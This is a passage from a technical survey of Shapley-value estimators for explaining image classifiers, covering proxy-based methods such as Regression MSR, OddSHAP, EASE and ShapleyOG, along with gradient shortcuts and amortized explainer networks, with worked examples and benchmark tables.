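No estimator was best in every setting. Stratified methods such as SVARM's variants did best when a coalition's value depended mostly on how many players it had, as in data valuation, where the players are training examples and a model usually improves with more of them. Kernel SHAP and related regression methods did best at explaining individual predictions, where showing one more feature can make the score jump. Permutation sampling and unbiased Kernel SHAP were in between.

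Regression methods became less accurate when large interactions dominated the game, as they did in data valuation. Smaller interactions were more important in the games that explained single predictions.

Image classifiers belong to the group in which regression methods did best, but only three of the 100 games used images. One used a ResNet-18 with 14 superpixels, and the other two used vision transformers with 9 and 16 patches. The group also includes games based on tables and text, so its result may not apply equally to each image game. A stratified method might work better for an image whose score depends mainly on how much of it is visible, such as a close-up of a uniform texture.

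A later comparison by Fumagalli and colleagues supports the choice of regression. On the 16-patch transformer, with paired sampling and 1,705 runs, the mean squared error was $3.5\times10^{-5}$ for Leverage SHAP, $5.7\times10^{-5}$ for SVARM and $1.2\times10^{-4}$ for both permutation sampling and MSR. These errors are small, typically about 0.006 per patch for Leverage SHAP, but the runs covered about 2.6% of the 65,536 coalitions, and covering that share is infeasible with 196 patches.

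## Estimators that fit a model of the classifier's responses

Kernel SHAP's sampling error comes from interactions that its additive formula can't represent. The estimators in this section fit a more flexible function, called a game proxy, to the coalitions that the classifier has already scored, then compute the proxy's Shapley values exactly. The proxy has to be flexible enough to match the scores but simple enough that computing its Shapley values doesn't take $2^n$ steps.

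Decision trees can do both. Each branching point tests whether one region is visible, and each endpoint, or leaf, gives a predicted score. If the tree reaches a leaf only when the face is visible and the ears are hidden, that leaf defines a small game between two regions. That game's Shapley values take only a few steps to compute, and because Shapley values are linear, the program can add them up over all leaves. Gradient boosting improves the fit by building many small trees in turn, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

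### Why a proxy alone stays biased

Suppose the proxy for the cat example is a tree that splits on the ears (1) and the face (2) but not the background (3). Even when fitted to all eight scores, it can only predict the average score for each combination of ears and face.

| Visible regions | Cat score | Tree's prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 (ears) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
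| 2 (face) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Only two of the tree's predictions are wrong, but its Shapley values are 2.75, 4.75 and 0 instead of the exact 2.83, 4.83 and 0.33. The tree was already fitted to every coalition, so a larger budget can't remove the difference. A bigger tree would fit this small game perfectly, but with 196 patches, a tree of practical size will almost certainly miss part of the value function.

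### Regression MSR: trees with a correction

Shapley values are linear, so the classifier's Shapley values are the proxy's plus those of the residuals. In the cat example, the residuals have Shapley values of 0.083, 0.083 and 0.333. Adding these to the tree's values gives the classifier's exact Shapley values.

Computing the residuals' Shapley values exactly would again require every coalition, but the program can estimate them from a sample. If $h$ is the proxy and $q(S)$ is the probability of drawing coalition $S$, the corrected estimate is

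$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(h)+\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m\frac{\rho_i(S_t)}{q(S_t)}\bigl[v(S_t)-h(S_t)\bigr]$$

As in plain MSR, $\rho_i(S)$ is the score's weight in the Shapley formula, positive if region $i$ is visible in $S$ and negative if it is hidden. Dividing by $q(S)$ corrects for how often the program draws $S$.

This estimate is correct on average no matter how poor the proxy is, as long as the program fits the proxy to one set of coalitions and computes the correction from another. If it used the same set for both, the residuals would look too small, because the proxy was already fitted to those scores.

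A better proxy makes the correction less noisy. Suppose the program has already scored the empty and complete images and draws one of the other six coalitions with equal probability. The plain MSR estimator, which uses no proxy, gives an estimate for the ears with a variance of 27.5. With the tree as the proxy, the variance is 0.035. The tree has an unfair advantage because it was fitted to all eight scores, but the example shows why even an imperfect proxy can greatly reduce the variance.

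Witter, Liu and Musco introduced a version with boosted trees in 2025 and called it Regression MSR. It works as follows:

1. The program draws coalitions and their complements, then runs the classifier on them.
2. It divides the sample into parts. For each part, it fits boosted trees to the coalitions in the other parts.
3. It computes the trees' exact Shapley values.
4. It corrects these values with the residuals from the part it left out.
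5. It averages the corrected values over all parts.

The correction requires no extra model runs. The time to fit the trees is proportional to the number of trees, coalitions and regions, so it is usually small compared with the classifier's running time.

### PolySHAP: adding interactions to the regression

PolySHAP, which Fumagalli, Witter and Musco published in 2026, keeps Kernel SHAP's regression but adds terms for groups of regions:

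$$g(S)=\sum_{T\in\mathcal T,\;T\subseteq S}\alpha_T$$

The list $\mathcal T$ contains the empty set, each individual region and some groups of regions. A group's coefficient $\alpha_T$ is added only when all of the group's members are visible, so it represents an interaction between them. The program then divides each coefficient equally among the members to get the Shapley values.

In the cat example, suppose the formula includes a term for the ears and face together. With all eight coalitions, the regression returns 1.83 for the ears, 3.83 for the face, 0.33 for the background and 2 for the pair. The fit is still imperfect. When only the ears are visible, the formula predicts 1.83 and the classifier gives 2. But splitting the pair's coefficient equally between the ears and face gives 2.83, 4.83 and 0.33, which are the exact Shapley values.

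This works for any choice of groups because least-squares fitting is a projection. If you drop a perpendicular from a point to the floor, and then another from there to a line on the floor, you land where a perpendicular straight from the point to the line would have landed. Here the point represents the classifier's scores, the floor represents the polynomials, and the line represents the additive formulas. Fitting an additive formula to the best polynomial therefore gives the same coefficients as fitting it to the classifier's scores. Those coefficients are the Shapley values, so the polynomial and the classifier have the same Shapley values.

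PolySHAP is therefore a consistent estimator without a correction from residuals. The extra terms reduce the misfits, which lowers the sampling error. In the cat example, the pair term reduces the sum of squared misfits from 4.67 to 0.67.

The drawback is the number of terms, since 196 patches form 19,110 pairs and 1,235,780 groups of three, and the time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that adding only the pairs to the formula leaves the estimated Shapley values unchanged if the program already evaluates each coalition with its complement. The same holds for every step from an odd group size to the next even one, so the first improvement comes from adding groups of three.

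### OddSHAP: keeping only the terms that matter

OddSHAP avoids the irrelevant terms by using a different set of building blocks, called Fourier terms. For a group $T$, the Fourier term is

$$\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

The parity function for a group of regions equals 1 if an even number of them are visible and −1 if an odd number are. Swapping visible and hidden regions reverses its sign only when the group has an odd number of members. Groups with an odd number of members therefore describe the odd part of the game. Only that part affects Shapley values, so the program can ignore groups with an even number.

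For the cat, four coefficients are enough: −1.375 for the ears, −2.375 for the face, −0.125 for the background and −0.125 for all three together. If $\beta_T$ is the coefficient of group $T$, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

For the ears, this gives $-2\,(-1.375-0.125/3)=2.83$.

Most odd groups presumably matter very little, so OddSHAP looks for the important ones before it runs the regression:

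1. The program evaluates $m$ coalitions in complementary pairs.
2. It fits boosted trees to the scores.
3. It rewrites the trees as a sum of Fourier terms and selects the odd groups with the largest coefficients.
4. It fits a new regression with all single regions and the selected groups, using half the difference between the two scores in each pair as the target.
5. It computes the Shapley values from the new coefficients.

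The third step comes from ProxySPEX, a 2025 method by Butler and colleagues for finding important interactions. OddSHAP uses the trees only to choose groups and discards their predictions. A poor choice of groups makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate still equals the exact values when the sample covers all coalitions, for the same geometric reason as in PolySHAP.

By default, OddSHAP fits one coefficient for every ten model runs. With 16 regions and 1,705 runs, it fits 171 coefficients, 155 of them for groups. With 196 patches and the shap library's automatic budget of 2,440 runs, it can fit coefficients for only 48 groups, although there are more than a million possible groups of three. Below 1,960 runs, there are too few coefficients to cover even the single patches, and OddSHAP returns the trees' own Shapley values without a correction, so it has the bias described above.

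Adding groups helped only up to a point, because with too many the regression started to fit noise. With 10,000 runs and the default setting, OddSHAP's error was at least six times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on every game in that test. But the default makes computing time grow with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes the regression take about eight times as long. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of groups when the number of runs is large.

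### EASE: sampling where the proxy is wrong

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* shows that, in large samples, many older estimators behave as if they corrected a proxy. Plain MSR's implicit proxy is zero everywhere, Kernel SHAP's is its best additive fit, and Stratified SVARM's comes from averages over coalitions of the same size. The estimators differ in how large their residuals are and how often they sample the coalitions with large residuals.

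The paper's own method, EASE, chooses both the proxy and the sampling probabilities to make the correction less noisy. It spends 20% of the budget on a pilot sample, from which it learns how large the residuals are for each coalition size. It then draws the remaining coalitions with probability

$$q(S)\propto\sqrt{\frac1{\binom nk}\sum_{|S'|=k}\;\sum_{i=1}^n\rho_i(S')^2\,\bigl[v(S')-h(S')\bigr]^2}\qquad\text{for }|S|=k$$

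The expression under the root is the average squared residual for coalitions of size $k$, weighted by its effect on the Shapley values. If the proxy is accurate for nearly complete images but inaccurate for half-covered ones, EASE samples more half-covered ones. Finally, EASE fits the proxy to one half of the data, corrects it with the other half, swaps the halves and averages the results.

The simpler version, EASE-FO, uses an additive formula as its proxy instead of trees, with two extra terms for the number of visible regions. A richer version lets each region's effect vary with coalition size, but it needs about $n^2$ coefficients, or 38,416 for 196 patches. In artificial games, it began to perform worse than EASE-FO as the number of players grew and the budget per player shrank.

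In artificial games with 40 players, EASE had a lower error than Regression MSR when both used the same additive proxy. The gap narrowed as simple effects explained more of the scores, as expected, since smaller residuals leave less for better sampling to improve. This comparison isolates the benefit of EASE's sampling and fitting, but it doesn't show that EASE beats Regression MSR when the latter uses its usual boosted trees.

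How much the learned probabilities help depends on the game. When the players were US states supplying training data, EASE's choice of coalition sizes differed by 46% of the draws from that of Leverage SHAP, which treats all sizes equally. On three tables of ordinary features, the difference was at most 7%, so equal treatment was already close to EASE's choice.

### ShaplEIG: letting earlier scores guide the next run

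EASE learns which coalition sizes to sample, but it doesn't distinguish between coalitions of the same size. If a photograph has a cat on the left and plain sky on the right, it would make sense to use more runs on combinations of cat patches. ShaplEIG, a 2026 method, can do this because it chooses each new coalition based on the earlier scores.

Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, explain how it works. The proxy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every coalition a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar coalitions have similar scores and measures similarity by

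$$k(S,S')=\sigma^2\prod_{j\text{ in only one of }S,\,S'}\beta_j$$

The product runs over the regions that are visible in one coalition and hidden in the other. The program learns each $\beta_j$, a number between 0 and 1, from the scores. For a patch of sky that hardly affects the classifier, $\beta_j$ should be close to 1, so two coalitions that differ only in that patch count as nearly the same. The constant $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale.

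Shapley values are weighted sums of scores, so the model also gives an estimate and an uncertainty for each Shapley value. ShaplEIG then looks for the coalition whose score should tell it most about them. Apart from a constant factor, the expected information is

$$\log\frac{\operatorname{Var}[v(S)]}{\operatorname{Var}[v(S)\mid\phi]}$$

The numerator is the current uncertainty about the coalition's score, and the denominator is the uncertainty that would remain if the Shapley values were known. Suppose one coalition's score has a variance of 4, which would drop to 1, and another's has a variance of 10, which would drop to 8. ShaplEIG chooses the first, even though the second score is more uncertain, because most of the second score's uncertainty would remain even if the Shapley values were known.

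ShaplEIG is slow because it normally refits the model after every run, and the time for each fit grows with the cube of the number of scores. For a vision transformer with 16 regions, it took 2.1 hours for 2,048 runs, not counting the time to run the classifier.

### ShapleyOG: the same idea at a fraction of the cost

ShapleyOG, Rundel and colleagues' faster version, models only the odd part of the game. It starts by evaluating the empty and complete images and all coalitions that show only one region or hide only one. It then repeatedly scores many candidate pairs, each made up of a coalition and its complement, evaluates the most informative pair, and updates its model.

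The researchers prove that, for given values of $\beta_j$ and $\sigma^2$, this model produces the same Shapley estimates and the same choice of pairs as the full one. It needs only half as many data points, because each pair supplies one. The running time of the slowest step grows with the cube of the number of data points, so halving that number can make this step eight times faster.

ShapleyOG also refits the model only when the number of runs reaches a power of two and at the end. Between refits, it updates the earlier calculation instead of starting again. With 16 regions and 2,048 runs, it refits seven times instead of after nearly every run. This schedule contributed most to the speed-up on the larger games.

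A faster method of computing the uncertainty of the Shapley values becomes important when there are many regions. On a table with 1,024 columns, the faster method took 14 seconds per explanation to compute the uncertainty, with no measurable loss of accuracy. ShaplEIG's method had not finished one such calculation after 24 hours.

Rundel and colleagues found that, across 15 games, ShapleyOG reduced overhead (all computing time except the model runs) by a factor of 233 to 1,634 compared with their own implementation of ShaplEIG. For the vision transformer, overhead fell from 2.1 hours to 22 seconds. The typical error was about the same, at 1.03 times ShaplEIG's, but the ratio ranged from 0.53 to 1.48 between games.

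### When adaptive choice pays

Even the faster method takes time to decide what to evaluate next, so its advantage depends on how slow the classifier is. Rundel and colleagues compared the estimators at equal total time, pooling results from 14 games. When each model run took 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. When each run took about 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than all the non-adaptive methods they tested, for budgets of a few thousand runs.

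In the game with DINOv2, a large vision transformer, and 16 regions, ShapleyOG's overhead was 41 seconds for 2,048 runs with the larger set of candidates used in the main tests. If each run takes 0.1 seconds, the runs take 205 seconds and the overhead adds a fifth. If the model processes 1,000 images a second, the runs take two seconds and ShapleyOG's adaptive estimate takes about 43 seconds in total, not much less than the minute or so needed for the exact calculation.

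The overhead also grows faster than the number of runs. For the same game, it rose from 108 seconds at 4,096 runs to about six minutes at 8,192. For a table with 111 columns, it was 15 minutes at 8,192 runs.

Graphics cards further weaken the case for adaptivity, because they are fastest when they process hundreds of masked images together and ShapleyOG chooses only two coalitions at a time. The 0.1 seconds should therefore be compared with the time for a small batch, not with the average time per image in a large one. Adaptive choice looks more promising for slow models, such as the CT network that took about four seconds per coalition, but Rundel and colleagues didn't test it on medical scans.

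### Results on images

Fumagalli and colleagues also tested the proxy-based estimators in their comparison on the 16-patch vision transformer, mentioned earlier for Leverage SHAP and permutation sampling. The errors below are for 30 ImageNet photographs and 1,705 model runs, in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Estimator | Mean squared error | Median squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression MSR | 1.0 | 0.89 |
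| OddSHAP | 1.3 | 0.86 |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| PolySHAP with groups of up to three | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Boosted trees without correction | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Permutation sampling | 12 | 9.1 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across all eight games in the study. On images, its mean error was slightly higher than that of the older Regression MSR and its median error was slightly lower, but the difference is too small to prefer either method. Both had about a third of Leverage SHAP's mean error.

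Without the correction, the boosted trees had a mean error 4.6 times as large and did worse than Leverage SHAP, even though Leverage SHAP uses only an additive formula. PolySHAP probably had too many coefficients for its budget. Groups of up to three among 16 regions require 696 coefficients, which leaves fewer than three runs for each.

Another method in the study, a fractional factorial design, evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more regions. It did very well on several tree models, but its mean error on the vision transformer was $5.3\times10^{-4}$, about 15 times that of Leverage SHAP. Interactions among five or more regions apparently matter in this network, so it is risky to use an estimator that ignores them for images.

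Rundel and colleagues tested three image classifiers, again with 30 images each. They report the geometric mean of the normalised error, which is the squared error divided by the squared size of the exact values.

| Classifier and regions | Runs | ShapleyOG | OddSHAP | Regression MSR | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 14 superpixels | 256 | $1.8\times10^{-3}$ | $8.2\times10^{-3}$ | $6.4\times10^{-3}$ | $2.1\times10^{-2}$ |
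| | 2,048 | $3.3\times10^{-6}$ | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | $7.1\times10^{-5}$ | $1.2\times10^{-3}$ |
| | 8,192 | $4.7\times10^{-9}$ | $5.9\times10^{-7}$ | $2.2\times10^{-6}$ | $9.9\times10^{-5}$ |
| ViT, 16 patches | 256 | $2.5\times10^{-2}$ | $3.4\times10^{-2}$ | $3.2\times10^{-2}$ | $4.8\times10^{-2}$ |
| | 2,048 | $5.1\times10^{-4}$ | $1.2\times10^{-3}$ | $1.1\times10^{-3}$ | $3.7\times10^{-3}$ |
| | 8,192 | $5.2\times10^{-5}$ | $8.5\times10^{-5}$ | $7.5\times10^{-5}$ | $5.1\times10^{-4}$ |
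| DINOv2, 16 patches | 256 | $3.7\times10^{-2}$ | $3.6\times10^{-2}$ | $3.4\times10^{-2}$ | $6.9\times10^{-2}$ |
| | 2,048 | $6.5\times10^{-4}$ | $1.2\times10^{-3}$ | $7.6\times10^{-4}$ | $4.2\times10^{-3}$ |
| | 8,192 | $5.7\times10^{-5}$ | $7.4\times10^{-5}$ | $3.7\times10^{-5}$ | $5.0\times10^{-4}$ |

The square roots of these figures give the size of the error relative to the size of the exact values. For DINOv2, ShapleyOG's relative error was about 19% at 256 runs and 2.5% at 2,048.

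ShapleyOG was far ahead on ResNet-18 and moderately ahead on ViT, but Regression MSR did better on DINOv2 at both 256 and 8,192 runs. Regression MSR beat ShapleyOG on DINOv2 at four of the six budgets tested when errors were averaged with the ordinary mean, which gives more weight to images with large errors.

The pooled results hide how differently the estimators rank on DINOv2. Averaged over 14 games, ten of which use tabular data, ShapleyOG ranked between 1.3 and 1.5 among seven estimators at every budget. At 8,192 runs, OddSHAP ranked 2.0 and Regression MSR 3.1. On DINOv2 at the same budget, Regression MSR had the best rank, 1.6, compared with 2.3 for ShapleyOG and 2.4 for OddSHAP.

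The EASE study included a test on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with each image divided into 16 patches and grey as the baseline. Across 30 images, EASE-FO had the lowest error at most budgets up to 3,200 runs, and its advantage was clearer than on the three tables of ordinary features. The listed competitors include Regression MSR and PolySHAP but not OddSHAP or ShapleyOG, so it is still unclear how the newest methods rank.

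It is also unclear whether Regression MSR would do as well on images divided into many more regions. Rundel and colleagues tested it on five tables with 64 to 111 columns and found that, at 8,192 runs, its error was about 3 to 11 times that of Leverage SHAP. But Fumagalli and colleagues found Regression MSR more accurate than Leverage SHAP on two tables of similar width. The two groups used different software to build the boosted trees and explained different models, so the result may depend on how well the trees fit the responses of the model being explained.

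## Gradient shortcuts and networks trained to predict Shapley values

The estimators described so far need hundreds or thousands of model runs for each new image. Gradient methods avoid most of these runs by using the network's internal calculations. Explainer networks do the heavy computation during training, then produce the scores for a new image in a single pass.

### Fading the picture in

A gradient shows how much the class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Software computes it for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network, which takes about as long as a few ordinary runs. The gradient at the original image can be misleading, because a score close to its maximum barely responds to small changes. Integrated gradients therefore fades the picture in from a baseline $b$ to the image $x$ and averages the gradients along the way:

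$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, the same total as Shapley values with that baseline.

Gradient SHAP, part of the shap library, uses a variant called expected gradients. It picks a random background photograph as the baseline and a random $\alpha$, computes the gradient at that point, multiplies it by $x_i-b_i$, and averages the results over many draws. 200 draws take 200 forward and backward passes, however many pixels the image has.

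With a single baseline, the result is the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for players that can take part to any degree. All regions fade in together instead of appearing one at a time. Expected gradients averages this value over baselines.

The two values can agree. In the cat example, let $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ be the degree to which the ears, face and background have faded in, from 0 to 1. Suppose the score of a partly faded picture is

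$$2t_1+4t_2+t_3+2t_1t_2-t_1t_3-t_2t_3+t_1t_2t_3$$

This formula gives the correct score for all eight coalitions. When every region has faded in to degree $t$, the gradient for the ears is $2+t+t^2$. Its average over $t$ from 0 to 1 is $2+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\approx2.83$, the exact Shapley value.

Replacing $2t_1t_2$ with $2t_1^2t_2$ leaves every coalition's score unchanged, because $0^2=0$ and $1^2=1$, so the Shapley values stay the same. But the ears now receive 3.17, and the face receives 4.5 instead of 4.83, because the gradients depend on half-faded pictures that appear in no coalition. More steps along the path would not remove this difference.

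The two values are guaranteed to agree if the score changes linearly whenever one region fades in and the others stay fixed. Image networks usually don't behave this way.

Unlike Shapley scores, the Aumann–Shapley scores of separate areas add up to the score of the combined area, as *OperatorSHAP* (2026) states for games on continuous domains. A user can therefore compute pixel scores first and add them up within patches.

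### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP runs the network on the image and on a baseline image and records how much each neuron's activity differs between the two. It then divides the difference in the class score among the neurons that fed into it, then divides each neuron's share among its own inputs, and continues backwards layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

The method is based on an earlier one called DeepLIFT. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which amounts to

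$$c_i=C\,\frac{w_i\,\Delta_i}{\sum_j w_j\,\Delta_j}$$

Here $C$ is the credit a neuron passes to its inputs, $c_i$ is the share that goes to input $i$, $w_i$ is that input's weight, and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the input's values for the image and the baseline. Each input therefore receives credit in proportion to how much it changed the neuron's weighted sum. Deep SHAP repeats the calculation for several background images and averages the results. The averaging itself adds no bias, because marginal Shapley values are also averages of Shapley values computed with single baselines.

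The bias comes from how credit is divided inside the network. Suppose an ear detector outputs 1, a face detector outputs 3, and the next neuron adds them, subtracts 3 and replaces any negative result with zero. Its output is 1 when both detectors are active and 0 when only one is. The Shapley values are therefore 1/2 each, but the Rescale rule gives the ears 1/4 and the face 3/4. An alternative called RevealCancel treats the positive inputs as one player and the negative inputs as another, so it doesn't help here, where both inputs are positive.

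Deep SHAP is exact for a given baseline if no nonlinear neuron combines several regions, since the score is then a sum of separate effects. But in an image network, most neurons beyond the early layers combine several regions. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe Deep SHAP as a biased estimator of marginal Shapley values in their 2022 survey. They also describe DASP, a less biased alternative that tracks uncertainty through the layers but assumes a baseline of zero and supports fewer types of layer.

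*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extends the Rescale rule to chains of different models, such as a neural network whose output goes into decision trees. The credit at each stage must add up to that stage's change in output, so the final scores have the correct total even if the credit is divided wrongly among the inputs, as in the two-detector example.

### FastSHAP: turning the regression into a training loss

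*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains an explainer network directly on Kernel SHAP's regression. This avoids the need for many training images labelled with exact Shapley values, which would require the same computation the network is meant to replace.

For one image, Kernel SHAP looks for the coefficients that best predict the scores of masked images. FastSHAP replaces these coefficients with the output of a network $\hat\phi_\theta(x,y)$ and averages the squared misfit over images $x$, classes $y$ and coalitions $S$:

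$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,y}\,\mathbb E_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{xy}(S)-v_{xy}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_{\theta,i}(x,y)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The program draws coalitions with the same probabilities as Kernel SHAP. In each training step, it masks some images, runs the classifier on them and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the misfit.

Training the network this way requires no exact Shapley values, because each image's Shapley values are the coefficients that minimise the expected misfit under the constraint on the total. A network that reached this minimum for every image would therefore output exact Shapley values. In practice, training uses only a few coalitions of each image, so the network has to learn from similarities between images.

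The scores must also have the correct total. A normalisation step divides any shortfall equally:

$$\hat\phi_i\leftarrow\hat\phi_i+\frac1n\Bigl(v(N)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_j\hat\phi_j\Bigr)$$

If a network returns 2.5, 4.5 and 0.4 for the three regions of the cat image, the total is 0.6 too low, so the correction adds 0.2 to each value. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never increases the combined squared error, which here falls from 0.23 to 0.11. The estimate for a single region can still get worse, as it does for the background, which moves from 0.4 to 0.6 although its exact value is 0.33.

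On census data, the average distance from the reference values was 0.050 without normalisation, 0.041 when the researchers applied it only after training, and 0.023 when they also applied it during training. They did not use normalisation for images, so the image scores may not add up to the correct total.

On tabular census, news and bankruptcy data, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy, while permutation sampling with reversed orders needed 200 to 500.

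### What the shortcuts achieve on photographs

Jethani and colleagues also compared these methods on two ResNet-50 classifiers, dividing each image into 196 regions. They used insertion and deletion tests that track how often the classifier keeps its original answer. A separate network, trained with masking, made the predictions for partly hidden images.

| Method | CIFAR-10: deletion (lower is better) | CIFAR-10: insertion (higher is better) | Imagenette: deletion | Imagenette: insertion | Minutes per 1,000 Imagenette pictures |
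|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP, masking-trained classifier | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586 |
| Kernel SHAP, zero baseline | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1,090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 6.0 |

Deep SHAP did much worse than FastSHAP on deletion but about as well on insertion for CIFAR-10. These results don't measure Deep SHAP's bias, because the methods explain different games and the study includes no comparison of Deep SHAP or integrated gradients with exact Shapley values on images.

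FastSHAP's lead over Kernel SHAP is also less impressive than it looks, because Kernel SHAP ran with the shap library's default settings. Those settings probably give very noisy maps when an image is divided into 196 regions.

Training FastSHAP took 146 minutes for Imagenette and 694 for CIFAR-10, apparently including the time to train the classifier on masked images. Kernel SHAP with the same kind of classifier required 73 and 362 minutes of training. At the speeds above, FastSHAP takes less total time than Kernel SHAP after about 125 Imagenette images or 720 CIFAR-10 images.

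### ViT Shapley

Covert and colleagues adapted FastSHAP's loss to vision transformers and called the result ViT Shapley. Their explainer starts as a copy of the classifier trained with masking, which already recognises objects and keeps a separate token for each patch. They replace its classification layer with one attention layer and three fully connected layers. Each patch token then yields one score per class, so a single pass explains every class. The network applies the normalisation step during both training and use.

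The program evaluates 32 coalitions per training image, in complementary pairs, and goes through the training set 100 times. Starting from a trained network reduced the test loss from 4.341, for a transformer trained from scratch, to 4.318 for the chosen design. The difference looks small, presumably because most of the loss comes from interactions that no set of separate scores can reproduce.

The loss is therefore above zero even for a perfect explainer. If $\mathcal L^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values, Covert and colleagues prove that

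$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|\le\sqrt{2H_{n-1}\bigl(\mathcal L(\theta)-\mathcal L^*\bigr)}$$

where $H_{n-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}$. The left-hand side is the average distance between estimated and exact values over images and classes. Reducing the loss to its minimum therefore reduces this distance to zero.

For a single image, if the explainer's scores have the correct total, their squared distance from the exact Shapley values is exactly $2H_{n-1}$ times the excess loss. Suppose an explainer returns 3, 5 and 0 for the cat. Its loss is 0.833, compared with 0.778 for the exact values. With three regions, $2H_2=3$, and three times the difference in loss is 0.167, which equals the squared distance.

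With 196 patches, $2H_{195}$ is about 11.7. An excess loss of 0.001 would then allow an average distance of 0.108, or roughly 0.008 per patch, which is more than the average Shapley value of a patch when the explained output is a probability. A user can't calculate the excess because $\mathcal L^*$ is unknown, but can still compare two explainers' losses on held-out images to see which is more accurate on average.

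The experiments used everyday photographs (ImageNette), bone X-rays (MURA) and photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog (Pets). In the table below, faithfulness is the correlation between the total score of a set of patches and the drop in the prediction when those patches are hidden. RISE scores a patch by the average prediction over random masks that leave it visible.

| Method | Deletion: ImageNette | MURA | Pets | Faithfulness: ImageNette | MURA | Pets |
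|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.307 | 0.388 | 0.711 | 0.707 | 0.590 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.573 | 0.505 | 0.704 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| LRP | 0.779 | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.705 | 0.646 | 0.567 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.930 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.403 | 0.201 | 0.437 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.845 | – | – | – |

ViT Shapley's advantage was largest on the X-rays. On the other two datasets, the differences in faithfulness between ViT Shapley and both RISE and LRP were within the margin of error, and on Pets RISE did equally well on insertion. The tests also favoured ViT Shapley somewhat, because they evaluated images with hidden patches using the same masking-trained classifier that had supplied its training scores.

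ViT Shapley's advantage was clearer for classes other than the correct one. On ImageNette, its faithfulness for these classes was 0.672, compared with 0.294 for integrated gradients and about −0.68 for RISE and LRP, which tend to produce similar maps for every class. But the explainer's errors were also most visible for these classes. It scored only 0.093 on insertion for them, compared with 0.158 for nearly converged Kernel SHAP values.

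### When the training pays off

Training the explainer took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA, and each explanation then took about 10 milliseconds. Kernel SHAP needed 30 minutes to two hours per picture to come close to convergence, so it could explain only 10 to 38 pictures in 19 hours.

That comparison overstates the explainer's advantage, because the Kernel SHAP values were more accurate than the explainer's. Kernel SHAP needs about 40,000 paired runs to match the explainer's accuracy, which would take four minutes per image at the same speed. Training the explainer would then save time overall after about 285 ImageNette images, or about 900 MURA images if those also take four minutes each.

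Training the network compares less favourably with sampling when measured in model runs instead of hours. With 9,469 training images, it took about 30 million masked runs, as many as Kernel SHAP would need to explain 760 images at the same accuracy. A more efficient estimator than Kernel SHAP would explain more images with the same number of runs. For a few dozen images, sampling is the better choice unless the user needs answers immediately.

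### Training on noisy estimates

In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a simpler method to train an explainer network. They run an ordinary estimator briefly on each training image, then train the network to predict the noisy results. "Amortization" means spreading the computation used for training over many explanations.

For one image, let $\tilde\phi$ be a noisy estimate and $\hat\phi$ the network's prediction. The expected training loss splits into two parts:

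$$\mathbb E\|\hat\phi-\tilde\phi\|^2=\|\hat\phi-\mathbb E\tilde\phi\|^2+\mathbb E\|\tilde\phi-\mathbb E\tilde\phi\|^2$$

The last term is the noise in the estimates, and the network's prediction doesn't affect it. The loss is therefore lowest when the network predicts the average estimate. If the estimator is unbiased, this average is the exact Shapley value.

In the cat example, a network trained on many estimates from single random orders would do best to predict 2.83 for the ears, even though no single order gives that value. But Kernel SHAP restricted to the ears and face returns 3, 5 and 0 even when it uses every coalition, so a network trained on its estimates would learn to predict those wrong values exactly.

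Noisier estimates may require more training. For a simple linear explainer, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss that grows with the noise and is inversely proportional to the number of training steps. Averaging out the noise also relies on similar images having similar Shapley values, because each image comes with only one estimate. A large network could memorise the noise if it were trained on too few images.

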